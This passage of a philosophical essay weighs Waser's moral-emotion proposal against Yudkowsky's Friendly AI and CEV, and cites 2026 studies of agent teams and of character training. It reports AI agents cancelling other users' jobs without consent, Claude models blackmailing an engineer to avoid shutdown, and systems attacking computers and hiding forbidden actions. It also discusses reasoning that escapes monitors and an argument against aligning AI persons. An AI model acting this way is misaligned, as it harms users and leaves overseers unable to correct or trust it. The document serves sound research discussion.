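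The argument depends on whose goals the definition of wisdom counts. If it counts everyone's, a wise agent is benevolent by definition, but we still need a reason to expect machines to become wise. If it counts only the agent's own, a wise agent could have thousands of goals and no use for people in any of them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a general reason for doubt with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which could serve even the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

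Some philosophers think that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would be moral anyway, because moral reasoning improves along with other reasoning. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't make an agent care about it. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might still write excellent ethics papers. It could also reconsider its goal, but like the chess robot, it would normally have no reason to change it.

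Dung also responds to an argument that a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths and 41 per cent towards the link between judgement and motivation. Dung replies that this link is a condition on what we call a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, it follows only that the statement wasn't sincere.

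Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a score that its makers choose. Engineers can train systems to maximise almost any score, including badly chosen ones that a game-playing program maximises by going round in circles for ever. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any score could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs, but Waser's argument depends on the answer being no.

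Bostrom mentions one exception that would help Waser more than Waser's own definition of wisdom does. An agent that loses good deals because its partners can't trust it has a reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, and to let others verify that it has done so. It would then keep cooperating even after it stopped needing anyone. But the agent has to make this change while it still needs partners, and they have to be able to read its goals. Waser's protected moral emotions could serve the same purpose, with the designers making the commitment for the machine before it is strong.

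### A rule against being peerless

One rule Waser wanted to build into those emotions was that "no self will want to be without peer". He thought an entity of unmatched power, size or speed causes a community far more trouble than it is worth. Speed, for instance, leaves less time to find and correct mistakes. His examples from human life were immense corporations and governments captured by small groups of selfish people.

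The rule keeps every agent in the version of the game where cooperation is in its interest. It is a sensible response to Fox and Shulman, but it gives up part of the original claim. A machine about to have no equals has no selfish reason to hold back, so its designers have to impose the restraint. Waser also doesn't explain how the rule fits with self-improvement and efficiency, two of the subgoals he lists.

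Waser endorsed a related argument from the same symposium, that having as many diverse others as possible may be the only way to ensure humanity's survival. *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) proposes that a seed AI improve itself in steps. Before moving up a level, it would have to raise human intelligence to that level, perhaps with brain implants or biotechnology, and confirm the result with a test. Nobody would then be superintelligent relative to anybody else.

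Cortese acknowledges that software is much easier to modify than a brain, and that changing a brain too quickly might break the continuity of the person. So the AI would spend most of its time waiting for us, and a rival that didn't wait would overtake it. Cortese also says the scheme avoids the need to design a goal that survives every round of self-modification. But the machine would have to keep treating human improvement as a necessary step through every rewrite, which is a goal of the same kind.

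### How groups of agents behave now

If Waser's rule worked, safety would depend on how machines behave among their peers. Two studies of AI agents offer some early evidence of this behavior, but each team of agents ran on a single model, so the studies are little help in judging the benefits of diverse minds.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made it impossible to meet both targets so they could see which one the agents would sacrifice.

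With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they used, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 and 35 points for the next two models, and only 1 and 5 points for the two weaker ones. But the gap did not always grow with ability. When the task was to recommend news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

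These agents shared a goal and had no reason to exploit one another, so suppressing selfishness would not have helped. Problems arose because each coder looked after its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, although the connection was weaker for the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with authority to change anyone's code.

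Waser's community is more like the teams in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), in which each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* compares such teams with a single coordinator serving everybody, across 77 scenarios. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64 and 32 per cent. Larger teams were also more passive, with the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything falling from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

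Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often defected by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually ended with a higher total score than runs of the same scenario without it. This fits poorly with the theory that defection is bad for everyone in the long run, though a single night may be too short to show long-run harm.

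The most encouraging result for Waser comes from a simulated clinic with a full calendar, where patients' agents had to find urgent appointments and rebook anyone who lost a slot. Without shared rules, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases, against 84.3 per cent for a single coordinator. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3 per cent when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With good shared rules, many agents did better than one, as Waser expected. But if cooperation were a strong attractor, the agents should have arrived at those rules on their own, and they did not.

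## How does the proposal differ from Friendly AI?

Waser and Yudkowsky agreed that builders should make a machine benevolent before it begins to improve itself. They disagreed about how to do this and whether the machine would deserve moral consideration.

### Three goals in Yudkowsky's architecture

Waser once thought the two approaches could be combined. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he claimed that his three goals, placed in Yudkowsky's 2001 architecture, would produce a Friendly AI. He also claimed that CEV would converge on the reasoning of an agent that behaves ethically to get help and avoid interference, so in effect he believed he already had the answer that Yudkowsky wanted a machine to work out.

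Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that if a moral argument is so clear that any open-minded person must accept it, then extrapolating people's wishes, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do, will find it without anyone writing it into the machine. CEV would therefore arrive at Waser's goals if he was right, while a machine built with those goals at the top would resist correction if he was wrong. This favours CEV, but only if somebody can build it, which nobody has done.

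Yudkowsky also thought that short lists of principles look adequate only because we imagine explaining them to a person, who shares our emotions and fills in what the list leaves out. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) similarly used research on motivation and moral psychology to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended theories based on what people would ideally prefer, which include CEV.

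LessWrong readers responded poorly to the three goals. One called the post "too confused to follow as a human" and much too confused to program into an AI. When others tested Waser's wording on awkward cases, he complained of straw men, and a reader replied that the cases only showed how many bad interpretations the wording allowed. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a programmer, who has to choose one interpretation.

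The discussion then turned into a quarrel about manners. Waser accused the site of being an echo chamber, one participant talked of banning his posts, and he agreed to post less. The single top-level goal he welcomed in the discussion has the same structure he attacks in Friendly AI.

### One goal at the top

Waser made that attack in a 2011 conference paper, *Rational Universal Benevolence*, in which he accused Friendly AI of putting all of humanity's eggs in one untested basket. In 2014 he wrote that a single supergoal could work only if nothing outside could interfere with the machine, the goal could not contradict itself, and no accident or attacker could replace it. Even if those conditions were met, he thought the plan would still be too dangerous because it lacked diversity.

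Yudkowsky had worried about much the same failure. He realised early on that a machine maximising a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, so he looked for a goal that people could keep correcting as the machine rewrote itself. He intended CEV to be such a goal, one that would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it.

He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about this because an American from 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have vetoed it. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

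CEV's built-in exit doesn't fully answer Waser because it relies on the same extrapolation as the rest of the system. A machine that misreads what people want may also misread their wish to stop it. The Last Judge would be a more independent check, but only a single one.

Waser's alternative has a similar weakness. A machine with several values needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them, and in hard cases that rule determines what the machine does. His moral score combines effects on seven subgoals, so whoever sets the weights has more or less written a supergoal. Having many separate machines is a better safeguard, because an error in one need not occur in the others. But if they all grow from the same downloaded seed, they may well share its errors.

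### Letting the machine work out what Friendliness means

Waser also objected that Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly machine to work out what Friendliness is without violating it. It is hard to see what would keep the machine Friendly before it had the answer. Waser thought the danger so obvious that he wondered whether the plan was a ruse to stop all work on machine intelligence until somebody solved an impossible problem.

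Programmers write a first definition of volition that is precise enough to run, and the machine uses it to find out which definition people would prefer. This procedure is not logically circular. The founders of a club do something similar when they write provisional voting rules, which the members then use to adopt permanent ones. Yudkowsky compared the procedure to a rough AI program building a better one. Waser wanted to build a seed AI himself, so he could hardly object to this kind of bootstrapping in general.

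But a lot depends on the first definition. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. But a machine that extrapolated badly would present its result as what humanity really wants, and people couldn't refute it just by pointing to their present opinions, because the procedure is meant to improve on those.

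### Whose wishes count

Waser wanted to replace CEV for humankind with "CEV-Self", which would cover every intelligent self, whether biological or not. He claimed that Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to save humanity regardless of how many other worlds and civilisations it sacrificed. He compared this to the trolley problem, in which someone at a railway switch chooses who will die, but with the switch permanently set to save humanity. Waser thought this policy would mark humans as selfish and put them in more danger in the long run.

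This goes further than CEV. A machine following CEV would act on what people would want after reflection, and people who would be horrified to destroy another civilisation would not want the machine to do it for them. Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices later generations might consider crimes. He proposed starting with the humans alive today and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship in the next round.

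Waser could reply that this lets insiders vote on whether outsiders get a vote, which has worked badly in the past. But starting with every self is also a problem, because software is easy to copy. If every copy counted, whoever ran the most copies would have the most influence.

It is also unclear how to extrapolate the wishes of a very young mind. Yudkowsky pointed out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should become a human adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's own volition might turn it into something else. Waser's seed would also be a young mind, and its extrapolated wishes would depend heavily on what its builders assumed it would become.

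### Whether a machine should have moral standing

Waser thought it unjust to build a mind to serve humans and give it no standing of its own. In *Safety and Morality Require the Recognition of Self-Improving Machines …* (2012), he argued that self-improving machines should be both moral patients, whose interests count, and moral agents, who are responsible for what they do.

The argument is that if morality exists to make cooperation possible, then "you ought to do this" means roughly "this is needed for cooperation", and people can check whether the claim is true. Waser reduces human morality to the single imperative "Cooperate!" and proposes a society that nearly everyone would want to join. The society's aim would be his third goal from LessWrong, with the number and diversity of participants also counted. A self-improving machine can participate, so its goals count too.

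One objection is that a serial killer's goals would count equally. Waser agrees that they would, but argues that the society should forbid killing because it reduces the number of participants and forces everybody else to spend time and resources on defence.

The argument is weak where it moves from cooperation to equal standing. If cooperation is the only reason to grant equal standing, a society has little reason to grant it to a machine that will work reliably without it. Waser adds John Rawls's idea of choosing the rules of a society without knowing which member you will be, and Peter Singer's idea of a widening circle of moral concern. Both are reasons to be fair to machines, but they depend on an argument that machines can be wronged. At the same symposium, Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby set much stricter conditions for moral agency, including self-conscious awareness and being alive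 in some substantive sense.

Waser also argues that servitude would be unstable. He concedes that the right architecture could make a machine try to be a willing slave, but predicts that a programming error or sabotage by machine-rights activists would almost certainly defeat the attempt. Granting machines rights might remove the activists' motive, but it would not prevent programming errors, which could just as easily disable the moral emotions in Waser's own design.

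Yudkowsky proposed to avoid enslaving an AI by building one that isn't a self. He thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" was a more accurate name for a Friendly AI. Waser thought this approach let fear overrule morality. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, went further and called it misguided to assign rights to all intelligent machines, whether their abilities are below or above the human level. They wanted engineers to build machines that maximise what humans value.

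Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that designers should not, in general, make an AI safe and aligned if its moral standing is similar to a human's. His reason is that a person with proper self-respect can't be relied on never to harm others when their own interests warrant it. For such an AI, he therefore rejects a defense that supporters of Friendly AI might offer, that a machine which enjoys helping people has nothing to complain about.

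Yudkowsky can accept that conclusion and avoid building persons, but Waser can't, because he thinks a machine needs a self to become intelligent at all. His 2012 design also places that self under a hidden monitor that can cut the machine's processor time and memory, which seems inconsistent with treating the machine as an equal member of the community.

### How many kinds of mind are stable

Yudkowsky argued that the range of possible minds is so large that nobody can reliably predict what a nonhuman intelligence will want. Waser doubted that the range of *stable* minds is nearly as large. He thought the important question was how many attractors lie close enough to a design to pull it somewhere unsafe. He therefore wanted a fairly human-like machine, since we best understand minds like our own, though he warned that assuming too much similarity could hide dangers.

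Waser takes his evidence from evolution. In the 2012 symposium paper, he describes "ratchets", traits so useful that a lineage rarely loses them. Unrelated aquatic animals keep evolving fins and streamlined bodies, and reciprocal help appears in guppies, vampire bats and monkeys. He expects minds to converge in a similar way.

But the convergence is in means, so stable minds may well have similar subgoals and still differ enormously in their final goals. A shark and a dolphin both have fins because both need to swim, but we can infer little from this about what else they have in common. Omohundro's chess robot has the same subgoals as many other agents, and one of them is protecting its final goal, which makes an alien goal more stable. Waser himself allows for exceptions such as parasites, which have prospered for a very long time by exploiting others.

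### Rice's theorem and proofs of safety

The remaining dispute is about proof. Yampolskiy and Fox challenged researchers to develop systems that "provably retain" human-friendly values through recursive self-improvement. Waser called logically perfect safety an impossible problem. The usual mathematical reason given for this view is Rice's theorem.

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. It says that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

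Suppose we had a perfect checker for the property "never sends the launch command". For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P in a sealed simulation and sends the launch command if P ever finishes. Q is safe exactly when P runs forever, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

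This rules out a checker that is right about *every* program, but a self-improving AI doesn't need one. It can look for a proof that a particular change is safe and reject the change if it doesn't find one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops never sends the launch command. Engineers have also proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification. An AI this cautious will reject some safe changes, possibly including the most useful ones.

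Self-reference causes a more specific difficulty. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. So an AI that reasons in such a system can't approve a successor solely on the grounds that it will act only on proofs from the same system.

Even a valid proof would show only that the AI's next version keeps the same goal. Yudkowsky considered that part relatively straightforward in theory. If the goal is to make humans smile, an AI that provably keeps it would still produce tiny smiley faces.

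### Locked emotions and a protected goal

Waser faults Friendly AI because an accident or an attacker could replace its supergoal. His own design relies on moral emotions that nothing is allowed to replace, so it depends more on locking part of the system against change than Yudkowsky's does. Waser reports that Yudkowsky rejected "sealing off the goal system" as a long-term solution and expected a Friendly AI to keep its goal because it wanted to.

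The two designs still differ in that Waser's uses guilt and shame to restrain whatever else the machine is pursuing. If one restraint fails, another may hold, whereas a machine with the wrong supergoal will apply all its intelligence to pursuing it. This is probably the best argument for Waser's approach.

But making rules unbreakable also preserves any mistakes in them, and Waser gives good reasons to expect some. In the symposium paper, he describes human moral feelings as a jumble of evolved reactions. He thinks disgust serves a moral purpose when people feel it at incest, but not when they feel it at the thought of drinking their own saliva from a glass. He urges people to stop acting on these reactions by reflex and to work out a morality that everyone can accept. Two years later, he wanted to give a machine unbreakable emotional rules before anyone had finished that work.

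Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never included an escape clause in case they had chosen the wrong ones. Waser's proposal has the same gap. He explains why the machine must not edit its emotions, but not who may correct them if the builders got them wrong.

### Whether a trained character holds in new situations

Both men were trying to give a machine values that would hold in situations its makers had not foreseen. Developers now try to do this by training language models. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested how well this works (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests that used fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before these tests were published.

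They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

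Another set of examples worked better. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Kutasov and colleagues matched the result from 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the test-like examples with only 3 million tokens of this advice, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour went back up to 19 per cent.

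In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results weaken the LessWrong objection that Waser's goals were too vague to program. The constitution is written in ordinary language, and a model that has read vast amounts of human writing has a good idea of what "selfish" means. But such a model has also read about villains, so being close to human minds, as Waser wanted, brings some human dangers. Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail occurred largely because safety training had left gaps, which the model filled with what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

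The experiments also suggest that explaining why an action is right works better than just demonstrating it. This is closer to Waser's 2012 wish for a learner that understands its own moral reasons than to his later wish for emotions that overrule reasoning. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test his design, since their models had no locked emotions. They acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

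In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more cautious. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, didn't test Waser's design either. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also worries that such problems will become harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down.
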